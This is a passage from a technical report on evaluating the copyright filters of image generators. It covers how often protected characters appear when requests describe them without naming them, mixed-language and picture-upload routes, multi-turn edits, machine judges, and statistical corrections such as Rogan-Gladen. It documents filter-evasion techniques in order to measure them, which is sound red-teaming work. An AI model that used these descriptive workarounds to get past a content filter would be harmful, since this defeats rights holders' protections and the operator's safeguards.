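How much the objection matters depends on what the tester claims. Hoag and colleagues distinguish inadvertent from adversarial requests but use the same indirect requests to test both. A keyword list or a 60-word description written from the character's name is a reasonable stand-in for a deliberate attempt to generate the character, but it poorly represents a request from someone who gets the character by accident.

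The rates for deliberate requests and accidental appearances should come from separate groups of requests, and the tester should record the intent when writing each one. For accidental appearances, the writers should get a task, such as a poster for a plumbing firm or a card for a child's birthday, without learning which characters the test covers. The tester has to keep all their requests, including the many that produce no protected character. If someone tries 500 everyday requests and reports only the 20 that produced Mario, readers can't calculate how often he appears.

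Suppose the filter fails to block the character in outputs from 4 of 200 everyday requests and 60 of 200 requests that deliberately describe the character. The leak rates are 2% and 30%. Combining them gives 16%, which isn't accurate for either group.

Between the two extremes, a tester can measure how much detail a request needs before the character appears. Chiba-Okabe and Su wrote a specific request for Winnie the Pooh, "a chubby, golden-yellow bear with a red shirt", and removed features until only "a bear" remained. The more specific requests tended to produce images that shared more with the character. If "a bear" is enough to produce Pooh, the company can hardly call the request contrived. That objection is much stronger if he appears only when the request lists every feature on the target sheet.

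### Writing and checking the descriptions

The target sheet should supply the features for each description. Most researchers have a language model write the descriptions, which is quick and treats every character the same way, but the results need checking. One description in the PREGen study gives Mario a blue cap. A generator that followed it would draw the wrong hat, and the filter might get credit for an error in the description.

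The length of the requests also needs to suit the system being tested. CopyCat's 60-word length kept its descriptions within the 77-token limit of older text encoders (a token is a word or part of one), and Hoag and colleagues capped requests at 75 tokens for a similar reason. Tests of systems that accept much longer requests need to include some, because users can send them. Hoag and colleagues also warn that a filter built on a language model may refuse more often when another language model wrote the request. Having people write some of the descriptions would show whether that happens.

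Every indirect request then needs a check for leaked names. Hoag and colleagues had several language models compile aliases, other models verify them and people review the final list. A program searched each request for the names and aliases. If a request failed this or another check, the program had it rewritten, and after five failed attempts it dropped the request. A tester should report how many requests were dropped and for which characters, because some characters are harder to describe without naming them.

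A search for names and aliases misses franchise words such as "Wakanda". The simplest solution is to put invented places, companions, series titles and catchphrases on a second list and report requests that contain them as a separate group. These words don't name the character, but they give a request filter an easy clue.

Some names also contain a word for one of the character's visible features. It is hard to describe Batman without mentioning the bat on his chest, or Spider-Man without mentioning a spider. Removing "bat" or "spider" would make the request less accurate, so a sensible rule is to allow a word if the target sheet lists it as a visual feature. The check then rejects "Batman" but accepts "an emblem of a bat".

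### Other languages, images, conversations and video

A test in English covers only part of a product that people use in many languages. Translating an indirect request can also introduce the character's name by accident. The Chinese name for the Minions, 小黄人, means roughly "little yellow people", so even a careful translation of that English description could name them directly. The leak check therefore needs a list of names for each language and a fluent speaker to review the results.

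Studies of general safety filters suggest that mixing languages or writing in a dialect can change whether a filter flags a request. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generation in the Global South, compared requests that mixed English with other languages to English-only versions. About 39% of the requests that the filter ShieldGemma flagged in English got past it in the mixed version, although they made up only 2.13% of all requests. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found a similar problem with five English dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English. The image generator handled the dialects about equally well, and the differences arose in the safety checks on the text. Neither study tested requests for characters, but a filter on those requests handles the same kinds of text.

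The leak rate in another language may be low because the image generator can't interpret the requests, rather than because the filter works. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that older generators seemed safer with non-English requests for this reason. Newer ones built on multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, could interpret the requests and produced more unsafe images. Testers should therefore use a separate unfiltered baseline for each language where one is available. Otherwise, they should at least confirm that the system can draw ordinary subjects from requests in that language.

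Many products also accept pictures, so a user might upload an image of the character, a rough sketch or a photograph of a person in costume and ask for changes. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a useful design for comparing these routes. It turns one description of a forbidden image into a text request, an edit of an uploaded picture, a combination of several pictures and a series of edits over four turns. Because the target stays the same, differences in the results help show how the route affects the output. The study measured the share of harmful images but had no category for characters.

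| Route | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

Most of the other routes did worse than plain text, but combining pictures made no real difference for Gemini 2.5. A tester can't assume that a filter's result on text carries over to uploads, or predict which route will be weakest.

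A four-turn conversation can deliver four images, which gives the character four chances to appear. It is fairest to count the whole conversation as one test case, record a missed output if any delivered image shows the character, and note the turn in which the character appeared. Comparing the result with four separate attempts at a single request then shows whether the conversation weakened the filter or only gave the system more tries.

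The tester should also use the same version of the product as the users the test is meant to represent, because refusal rates can differ widely between versions. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of wrongful refusals, found that DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless requests about individuals' privacy through the developer interface and 88% through ChatGPT.

For video, the target sheet may need to list movement, voice and catchphrases, and some requests should describe those instead of appearance. He and colleagues tested one video model, VideoFusion, and examined only the first, middle and last of 16 frames. Requests that named the character produced about 28 of the 50 characters. Rewriting the prompts and adding negative prompts reduced that to about 11, still many more than with any of the image models. In a longer clip, a character could enter and leave between the frames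 being checked, so requests in which the character arrives partway through should form a separate group.

### Harmless requests and unseen requests

Each protected character needs harmless requests similar enough to the protected ones that the filter might wrongly block them. For the Mickey of *Fantasia*, these could include the 1928 Mickey at a ship's wheel and a grey mouse with small ears in a wizard's hat. Requests for landscapes would produce few wrongful blocks with almost any filter, even an imprecise one.

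A request for another character from the same series, such as SpongeBob's neighbour Patrick Star, is harmless under *InGuard*'s policy but not for a filter that covers every character in the series.

Cheng and colleagues show how to produce such pairs in quantity. They had a language model write harmless requests that sound risky, in nine categories including copyright, and then turn a sample of them into harmful versions. Human reviewers checked 100 requests per category and agreed with the model on more than 92% of those it had passed as harmless. The researchers also kept only requests that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so the set is good at finding wrongful blocks, but the refusal rate it produces will probably be higher than ordinary users experience. A tester who wants the ordinary rate needs a second group of harmless requests that weren't selected this way.

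A developer that has seen the test requests can adjust its filter to pass them. CopyCat's code and data have been public since 2024, so a good score on those exact requests may show only that someone trained on them. Developers can also fit a method to the test requests without meaning to. Sarna and colleagues chose the wording of their instructions by trial and error, keeping the versions with the best results. That is a normal way to develop a method, but its final score should come from requests that weren't used to choose the wording.

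The tester should set some requests aside before anyone adjusts the filter. These held-out requests should cover the same characters and types as the rest, but in wording the developer has not seen. *InGuard* divides its requests by the picture they came from, so that the English version, the Chinese version and any rewrites all stay in the same half. A character test can likewise keep each original description together with its paraphrases. If the tester splits them at random, the developer may have trained on a near copy of a held-out request.

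When an outside tester sends a request to a commercial system, the company receives it too, so a held-out set is fully unseen only the first time it is used. Later rounds need new requests written to the same rules, with a few of the old ones repeated. If the filter does much better on the old requests than on the new ones, it has probably been fitted to the old ones.

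## Judging the images by machine and correcting for its errors

A filter test can produce more images than a few people can compare with a target sheet. Hoag and colleagues asked for up to two images per request, or about 50,000 across all their generators if none were refused. They judged the images with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text. Such a judge's error rate can exceed the leak rate, so the tester has to check a sample of its answers against human labels and correct the result.

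### From image to verdict

The judge receives only the finished image and a fixed instruction, not the request or the name of the character under test. Hoag and colleagues' instruction requires a machine-readable answer with three entries: whether the image shows any character, celebrity or logo; its standard name; and its location in the picture. Partial and stylized depictions count. If the picture is too generic for a single name, the answer should be "no". A program then compares the name with a list of the character's aliases. About one in ten correct flags had a name that wasn't on the list, so a person should check flagged images whose names don't match.

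If several characters appear, the machine judge following this instruction names only one, chosen by size, then position, then fame. It would not count a small R2-D2 behind a large C-3PO unless the tester changed the instruction.

To check which version of the character the image shows, the tester can then ask yes-or-no questions about the features on the target sheet, such as whether the mouse has a flesh-coloured face. A program can apply the sheet's basic rule to the answers. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that combine several reference pictures, similarly scores images with a checklist.

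### Comparing pictures, and asking people

Another kind of judge compares the output with reference pictures of the character. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program measures how close the output's embedding is to those of the reference pictures. Face-matching software for real people works the same way. *Character-Centric Understanding of Animated Movies* (2025) describes how to prepare such a system for cartoons. The researchers collected profile pictures and web images of each character, cut out the regions that seemed to show a figure, and trained the network to place pictures of the same character close together and pictures of different characters further apart.

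This method needs only reference pictures, so it can cover characters that a vision-language model has never learned to name. Its weakness is the similarity cut-off used to decide what counts as a match. Baranwal, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *Re:Cognize*, tested five networks on characters cut out of manga pages. Both correct and incorrect best matches scored above 0.7 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, so a high score didn't prove that a match was correct. With one reference picture per character, the best network ranked the right character first only about 37% of the time. Manga crops may well be harder to match than a large colour image, but a tester should still check any cut-off on the images at hand before adopting it.

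Simpler measures of distance between pictures do worse, and Sarna and colleagues chose human judges partly because such measures miss some obvious cases. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models to compare a picture with a reference picture. The system first tries to set aside elements that copyright does not protect, which imitates a court's comparison, but its score is not a legal finding. Three copies of GPT-4o score the similarity of the two pictures and revise their scores in light of each other's reasons for up to five rounds. Another model then gives the final score.

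Human panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree about borderline images, but testers check every other method against the panels' labels.

### CopyCat's check of its judge

He and colleagues checked GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that judges images in their CopyCat test suite, on 200 generated images, ten for each of 20 characters. Six of the researchers labelled the images independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of the images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65.

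Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its own share of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For GPT-4V, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is (0.825 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.65. Pairs of human annotators mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so GPT-4V was near the lower end of the human range.

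Kappa is most useful when few images show the character. If 50 of 1,000 images show it, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 95% of them, but its kappa is zero.

The researchers also tried including the character's name in the instruction. Every judge did worse, both on the original images and on a second set of 50 characters. The table gives accuracy, with kappa in brackets.

| Judge | Characters | No name in the instruction | Name in the instruction |
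|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Original set | 82.5% (0.65) | 69% (0.39) |
| LLaVA-34B | Original set | 78% (0.56) | 66.5% (0.35) |
| Claude Sonnet | Original set | 71% (0.43) | 65.5% (0.33) |
| GPT-4V | Second set | 80% (0.52) | 58.4% (0.26) |
| Claude Sonnet | Second set | 78% (0.49) | 49.1% (0.15) |

The likely reason is that an open question requires the judge to come up with a name, and a vague resemblance is seldom enough to prompt one. If the instruction mentions Mario, the judge may answer "yes" after seeing only a moustache and a red cap. This explanation suggests that the extra errors were mostly false flags, but the published figures do not show whether they were.

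He and colleagues also don't report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, which matters for CopyCat's best result, the drop to about 4 characters out of 50. A judge with 95% specificity would flag two or three of 50 images even if none showed the character. They argue that the judge's errors do not change the ranking of the methods they compared. That is plausible for large differences, but the absolute figure of 4 is much less certain.

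### Judges that flag too much

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* tested seven models on a harder set of 1,000 images of five characters, including Batman and Mario. Many of the images were deliberate lookalikes. Hoag and colleagues summarize the result as recall (sensitivity) above 0.8 and precision (the share of flagged images that really show the character) below 0.6. The original results vary more than this summary suggests. Recall was usually above 0.8 but fell as low as 0.70, and precision ranged from 0.37 for Batman to 0.82 for Mario.

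Claude 3.5 had perfect recall on all five characters. But its precision without examples was almost the same as the share of images that showed the character (0.42 against 0.41 for Spider-Man, for instance), so it must have flagged nearly every image and had a specificity close to zero. Adding a few labelled examples to the instruction raised precision in most cases, but usually not enough to make the judge reliable. The instructions also asked about infringement or copyright problems, which may have encouraged more "yes" answers than simply asking who is in the picture.

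Precision also depends on how many of the images show the character, so a tester can't carry it over from one test to another. If half the images show the character, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 is right in 95% of its flags. If only 2% do, as behind a good filter, the same judge is right in 27% of its flags.

Validations from 2026 give mixed results, partly because the judges were given different tasks. In the Sony test, the chosen judge was right on about 68% of labelled images. *MDMR-Bench* found that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 each agreed with the majority of five annotators about 85% of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro's kappa was 0.64, close to GPT-4V's in the CopyCat check. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studied where generators place objects, compared four smaller judges on the same human labels and got kappas from 0.47 to 0.81. *Whose Values Are Generated?*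 (2026) had judges choose which of two images gave stronger evidence of a cultural value, and no judge's kappa was above 0.30. None of these figures can replace checking the judge on images from the particular filter test.

### Correcting the rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for use with imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra for machine judges. The apparent rate is the share of images that the judge flags. It has two parts, the character images that the judge catches and the other images that it flags by mistake:

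apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 120 of 1,000 delivered images, an apparent rate of 12%. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. So about 82 images show the character. The judge flags 74 of them, misses 8, and wrongly flags 46 others.

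The formula applies only to images the judge has classified. If the 1,000 images came from 1,250 requests, and the filter refused the other 250, the leak rate is 82 out of 1,250, or 6.6%. Dividing the 120 flags by 1,250 before correcting would wrongly give 5.4%, because it assumes the judge also falsely flagged some of the refusals, which produced no images.

With these error rates, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel when a third of the images show the character. The judge reports too many when the true share is lower and too few when it is higher, which makes a filter look worse than it is. In the example from the start of the report, 400 of 1,000 unfiltered images showed the character, and the filter let through 50 of them along with 600 harmless images. This judge would flag 390 of the unfiltered images and 75 of the delivered ones, so the miss rate would appear to be 19% instead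 of 12.5%.

The correction fails when the apparent rate is lower than the judge's rate of false flags, because the result is then negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation software, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where people had found 23 defects, and no formula can recover a rate from that. The same paper also warns that sensitivity must be measured on the same unit as the rate. For example, a sensitivity measured on single video frames can't correct a rate for whole clips.

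### How wide the interval becomes

In practice the tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add up the three sources of uncertainty:

variance = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here A is the apparent rate, T the corrected rate, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, and n the number of images in the test. People have labelled m₁ images as showing the character and m₀ as not showing it. The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

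If the error rates in the example were known exactly, the interval would be 8.2% plus or minus 2.4 points. If they are estimated from 100 labelled images with the character and 100 without, the margin grows to 5.2 points and the interval runs from 3.0% to 13.5%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted formula, which gives 1.5% to 12.8%. Judging 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 5.2 to 4.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

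Specificity accounts for nearly all of that, since most of the images don't show the character. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, about five images without the character should be labeled for every one with it. With 200 labels, this split reduces the margin to 4.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

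If people labelled 200 randomly chosen delivered images and the tester ignored the judge, the margin would be 3.8 points, smaller than with the correction. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, where none of seven machine judges beat an equal number of human labels used directly. A machine judge is most likely to help when the true rate is near 50%, far from the rate a good filter should produce.

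### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels more efficiently. The tester adjusts the judge's rate on all the images by the average difference between human and machine labels on a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 1,000 images. People label a random 200 of them and find the character in 16, while the judge flagged 24 of the same 200. The judge's rate in the sample is 4 points too high, so the estimate is 12% minus 4 points, or 8%. A refinement called PPI++ weights the machine labels according to how well they track the human ones.

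A still simpler design draws separate samples from the images that the judge flagged and those it didn't. Suppose people find the character in 62 of 100 flagged images and 1 of 100 unflagged ones. The judge flagged 12% of all the images, so the estimated share that show the character is 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 8.3%.

The table compares these methods on the running example. All except the first use 200 human labels.

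| Method | Margin around 8.2% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 images with the character and 100 without | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels only, random sample | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | ±3.3 points |
| PPI++, random sample | ±2.9 points |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged images | ±2.4 points |

The last margin is somewhat optimistic. If about 1% of unflagged images show the character, a sample of 100 will contain none about four times in ten, and the tester might conclude that the judge misses nothing. Even if none of the 100 show the character, the true share could be as high as 3%, or 26 of the 880 unflagged images. Labeling more unflagged images is usually worth the effort.

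When flagged and unflagged images are sampled separately, the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be calculated with each group weighted by its share of the test. Here, flagged images make up half of the sample but only 12% of the test. The judge flagged 62 of the 63 labelled images that show the character and left 99 of the other 137 unflagged. Weighting these results gives a sensitivity of about 89% and a specificity of about 95%, compared with 98% and 72% from the raw counts.

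The Rogan-Gladen correction is still useful when the labels come from a different set of images. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the labelled set contains a different share of character images, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. But the judge must have the same error rates on both sets, and a filter can easily make them differ.

### Where machine judges fail

Suppose the image classifier and the judge use the same underlying model. In the earlier example, 250 character images reach the classifier and 50 get through. The model failed to recognize those 50, so a judge built on it may recognize only 10 of them. The tester would then report that the classifier misses 4% of character images, when it actually misses 20%. If the tester measured the judge's sensitivity on all 250 images before filtering, the judge would recognize 210 of them, a sensitivity of 84%.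 Correcting with that figure would barely change the 4%. Even an unrelated judge may do worse on images that have passed a filter, because the filter has removed the ones that are easiest to recognize.

Adding more machine judges may not solve this. The three judges in *Whose Values Are Generated?* agreed with each other (kappa 0.55) much more than their majority vote agreed with the human majority (kappa 0.15). A shared developer doesn't always cause bias, though. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four generators, but its net error was almost the same for that generator as for the other three.

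Machine judges can also fail to recognize obscure characters. Baranwal and colleagues cite an earlier test on one manga series in which three vision-language models named the characters correctly at most 1.1% of the time. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that their judge probably recognizes famous characters more often than others, which may exaggerate the difference in how often generators produce the two groups. CopyCat's second set of characters doesn't resolve how large this effect is, since it includes Bugs Bunny, Shrek and Snoopy. A low leak rate for an obscure character may therefore mean only that the judge failed to recognize the character.

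The company that runs a hosted judge can also update the model during a test without changing its name. A leak rate that falls between March and June might then reflect a new judge rather than a better filter. Hoag and colleagues considered only models with downloadable weights as judges, so that others could repeat the work.

### A validation recipe

The steps below use human labels from the outputs under test, which avoids relying on a judge's performance elsewhere.

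1. Fix the judge's model version, instruction and alias list before the main run. Show it official pictures of every character on the target sheets. If it can't name one, use reference pictures or human judges for that character. Choose between candidate judges on a separate set of labelled images, because the winner's score on the set used to choose it will be too flattering.

2. Run the judge on every delivered image, and on the unfiltered images if there are any. Save the images and the full answers.

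3. For each system and each filter setting, draw random samples of flagged and unflagged images. About 100 flagged and 200 unflagged is a reasonable start. Cover all the request types, since the judge may do worse on images from indirect requests. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) drew equal numbers of answers that its judge had marked right and wrong, so that the check covered both kinds of verdict.

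4. Have at least three people label each image, using the target sheet and reference pictures. Hide the judge's answer, the request and the name of the system, and shuffle the order. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull people towards it. Take the majority answer, and report how often the labellers disagreed.

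5. Calculate the rate from the two samples, weighted by the shares of flagged and unflagged images. For the interval, draw characters at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with whole scientific papers, because items from the same paper are not independent, and the same goes for images of one character.

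6. Have people check every image that will serve as an individual example. In the recommender audit, 8 false flags and 16 misses largely cancelled out, leaving the overall rate only 4 points too low, but the judge had still been wrong about 24 items.

7. Run the judge again on the labelled images at the end of the test. If its answers have changed by more than they do between two runs on the same day, judge all the saved images again with a single version and draw new samples for labelling.

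## How often current systems still produce the character

The most detailed public figures on commercial character filters come from the Sony AI test, which Hoag and colleagues ran in March 2026 and published in July. The test covers 201 entities, made up of 116 fictional characters (38 superheroes and villains, 43 other comic and cartoon characters, and 35 video game characters), 46 celebrities and 39 commercial logos. Each entity has nine requests. One gives only the name, two combine the name with a description, and six leave the name out (two short descriptions, two long ones and two keyword lists).

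The test produced two rates for each system. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system refused on content grounds. The occurrence rate is the share of all requests, including refused ones, that led to an image with recognizable material. It is nearly the same measure as the leak rate, but the judge looked for any character, celebrity or logo, not only the one in the request. An image of Mario counted even if the request was for Luigi, as did a picture of an unknown athlete in a shirt with a famous logo.

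Each request could return two images, but the published formula allows for only one, so it isn't clear whether a request with one recognizable image out of two counts as a full occurrence or half of one. Counting it as a full occurrence could give a much higher rate. If 28% of single images are recognizable and the two images are independent, 48% of requests produce at least one recognizable image. The real figure would probably be lower, because two images from the same request tend to resemble each other.

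### Results for the fourteen systems

The last column below is calculated from the other two. It gives the occurrence rate among requests that the system did not refuse.

| System | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Occurrence rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
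| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 34% |
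| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 22% |

All fourteen systems produced recognizable material. The eleven commercial systems each refused some requests, while the three open models, which the researchers ran on their own, refused none.

Systems that refused more requests generally had lower occurrence rates, but DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of requests and had about the same occurrence rate as Titan, which refused half. DALL·E 3's rewriting step may have removed some characters without a refusal, and the model, an older generator, may have been worse at drawing others. A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how many characters reach users.

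Google's three systems had occurrence rates at least as high as those of the unfiltered open models. Google's filters may still have had some effect, because its generators may be able to produce more characters than the open models can.

### Requests without the name

Averaged over all the systems, direct requests produced recognizable material about 50% of the time, and indirect requests did so 27–28% of the time. The systems refused only 7–8% of indirect requests. Whether the indirect requests were short descriptions, long descriptions or keywords made little difference on average.

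The average for indirect requests understates the rate for fictional characters because it includes celebrities, who rarely appeared. Weighting the published results by the number of characters in each category gives about 34% for fictional characters alone, both with long descriptions and with keywords.

Names had the most effect on the three strictest systems, Gen-4 Image, Nova Canvas and Titan, which each refused about 80% of direct requests. Logos make up 19% of the entities, and these systems rarely refused requests for them, so they must have refused almost every request that named a character or a celebrity. Adding a description to the name did not reduce the refusals.

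When the request only described the entity, in about 60 words, Gen-4 refused about 7% of requests, Nova Canvas 18% and Titan 42%.

| System | Superheroes and villains | Other comic and cartoon characters | Video game characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 Image | 18% refused, 43% recognizable | 10% refused, 22% recognizable | 7% refused, 19% recognizable |
| Nova Canvas | 40% refused, 14% recognizable | 23% refused, 11% recognizable | 29% refused, 9% recognizable |
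| Titan Image G2 | 66% refused, 17% recognizable | 55% refused, 13% recognizable | 48% refused, 19% recognizable |

Gen-4 blocked nearly every superhero requested by name but still produced something recognizable for 43% of the long descriptions. This difference isn't visible in its overall results. All three systems had similar occurrence rates for direct and indirect requests, roughly 15–20%, but most of the recognizable images from direct requests were logos, while those from indirect requests included many characters. A company could therefore truthfully report that leaving out the name made no difference to its occurrence rate, even if its filter blocked named characters and missed described ones.

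Each figure in the table comes from 70 to 86 requests, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little.

Titan was the only system whose refusal rate depended strongly on the length of the description. It refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. A longer description gives a request classifier more clues, but it may also produce a better likeness for an image classifier to catch, and the test can't separate these two effects.

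Some of the published indirect requests included more than visual details. The short description of Wonder Woman mentions her Amazonian heritage, and the one for the Apple logo says it belongs to a California technology company. Clues like these may have led a filter to refuse requests it would otherwise have let through. The Wonder Woman description also gives her golden hair instead of black, which could have made her less likely to appear. More careful descriptions might therefore produce higher leak rates than Sony AI found.

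He et al. had already reported the gap between names and descriptions for DALL·E 3 in 2024. In an informal trial from early that year, Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, ChatGPT refused to draw Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader or Bugs Bunny by name, but Microsoft's Bing Image Generator drew all three with the same DALL·E 3 model. This suggests that the refusals came from ChatGPT's own checks, since the model could draw the characters.

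### Logos, celebrities and fame

The three strictest systems refused only 1–2% of requests for logos, compared with about 30–70% in the other categories. DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of requests only for superheroes and villains. Developers evidently choose different things to block, so an average over all five categories depends heavily on how many entities of each kind the tester included.

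Celebrities appeared in only 7–8% of results from indirect requests, compared with 47–48% for superheroes. One reason is that faces are hard to describe in words. The published description of the actor Daniel Craig as a tall, lean man with short dark hair and blue eyes would fit many people. Hoag and colleagues add that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. Refusals also varied with the form of the request, as Nano Banana refused 39% of short descriptions of celebrities but only 4% of keyword lists.

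Famous entities appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, while the systems refused them only 1.2 times as often. The researchers had expected a bigger difference in refusals because they thought blocklists would concentrate on famous names. The language model Llama 3.1-8B chose the less famous entities. The fact that it could name them suggests they weren't very obscure, so the test can't show how filters treat characters that few people know.

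### The judge's error rates

All the occurrence rates depend on the judge, an open vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. It did best of 14 candidates on 14,809 labelled images, with an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors)

Hoag and colleagues don't publish the judge's specificity, but readers can calculate it. An accuracy of 67.7% means about 4,783 false positives and false negatives combined. Putting that total and the F1 score into the F1 formula gives about 5,942 correct flags. The target was present in 6,885 of the images, so the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

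| Labelled images | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 5,942 | 943 | 6,885 |
| Target absent | 3,840 | 4,084 | 7,924 |

The judge's sensitivity was therefore about 0.86 and its specificity about 0.52. It flagged nearly half the images in which the target was absent.

Using these error rates to correct the results of the main test gives nonsense. Leaving out refusals raises the 28% rate for indirect requests to about 30%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives

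(0.30 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.52 − 1) = −0.18 / 0.38, or about −47%

A rate of 50% among delivered images would fall to about 5%. With a specificity of 0.52, the judge would flag about 48% of images even if none showed anything recognizable. Eleven of the fourteen systems had rates below 48%.

The negative result means that the judge wrongly flagged images far less often in the main test than in the labelled set, not that the systems produced no characters. The clearest evidence comes from FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing. The judge flagged only 1–4% of its results for indirect celebrity requests, so it can have wrongly flagged at most 4% of them.

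The labelled set was unusually hard. The researchers searched the web for images of each entity and generated others with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and people then marked whether that particular entity was present. Many of the "absent" images were probably near misses, such as a poor attempt at the character or a picture of someone else from the same series. The labels also covered only the named entity, while the judge's task was to detect any recognizable character. If a search for Luigi returned a picture of Mario, the label would be "absent", but the judge would be right to flag the image. The calculation above counts that correct answer as a false flag, so 0.52 is lower than the judge's real specificity.

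The sensitivity figure covers only 123 of the 201 entities, because the researchers kept positive images only for entities that had at least ten. They did not measure how often the judge misses the other 78, which may well be the ones that generators are worst at drawing and judges are worst at recognizing.

The true share of delivered images that were recognizable is therefore uncertain for indirect requests. If the judge's sensitivity was 0.86 and its specificity 0.95, the share was about 31%. If its specificity was instead 0.80, the share was 15%. A few hundred human labels on images from the main test would have narrowed this range considerably, but Hoag and colleagues did not collect any.

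The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same judge looked at all the images. Among requests that weren't refused, the judge found the character in 52% of Imagen 4's images and 22% of Nova Canvas's. For false flags alone to explain that gap, the judge would have to wrongly flag an extra 30% of Imagen 4's images, which is unlikely. Stable Image Core, at 42%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, at 41%, are too close to rank. Comparisons between categories are less reliable than comparisons between systems, since the judge could more easily mistake a stranger in a cape for Superman than a dark-haired stranger for Daniel Craig.

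Refusal rates don't depend on the judge, so the finding that the strictest systems refuse names far more often than descriptions is solid. The main uncertainty is why a request was refused. A filter for violence or nudity could have returned the same error code, but the researchers reviewed their requests and found nothing explicit. Nano Banana had no code for filtered content, so they counted its "unknown" errors as refusals after checking by hand that these occurred on requests that other systems had refused.

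### Sony's interest in the result

Sony owns characters of the kind that the test covers, including Aloy, the heroine of its Horizon games, who is on the list of entities. An earlier Sony AI paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?*, names Sony, Marvel and Nintendo as companies whose characters the generators of the time could reproduce from a name or a description.

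A rights holder benefits from a finding that filters leak, and a judge that flags too much makes that finding more likely. Nothing suggests that Sony AI chose the judge for this reason. It picked the candidate with the best F1 score, published the scores, and used a model that others can download and check. Hoag and colleagues also warn against using the results to assess legal risk or compliance. A lawyer who relied on the occurrence rates in court should still expect questions about the judge and Sony's interests.

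### VN.ai's survey

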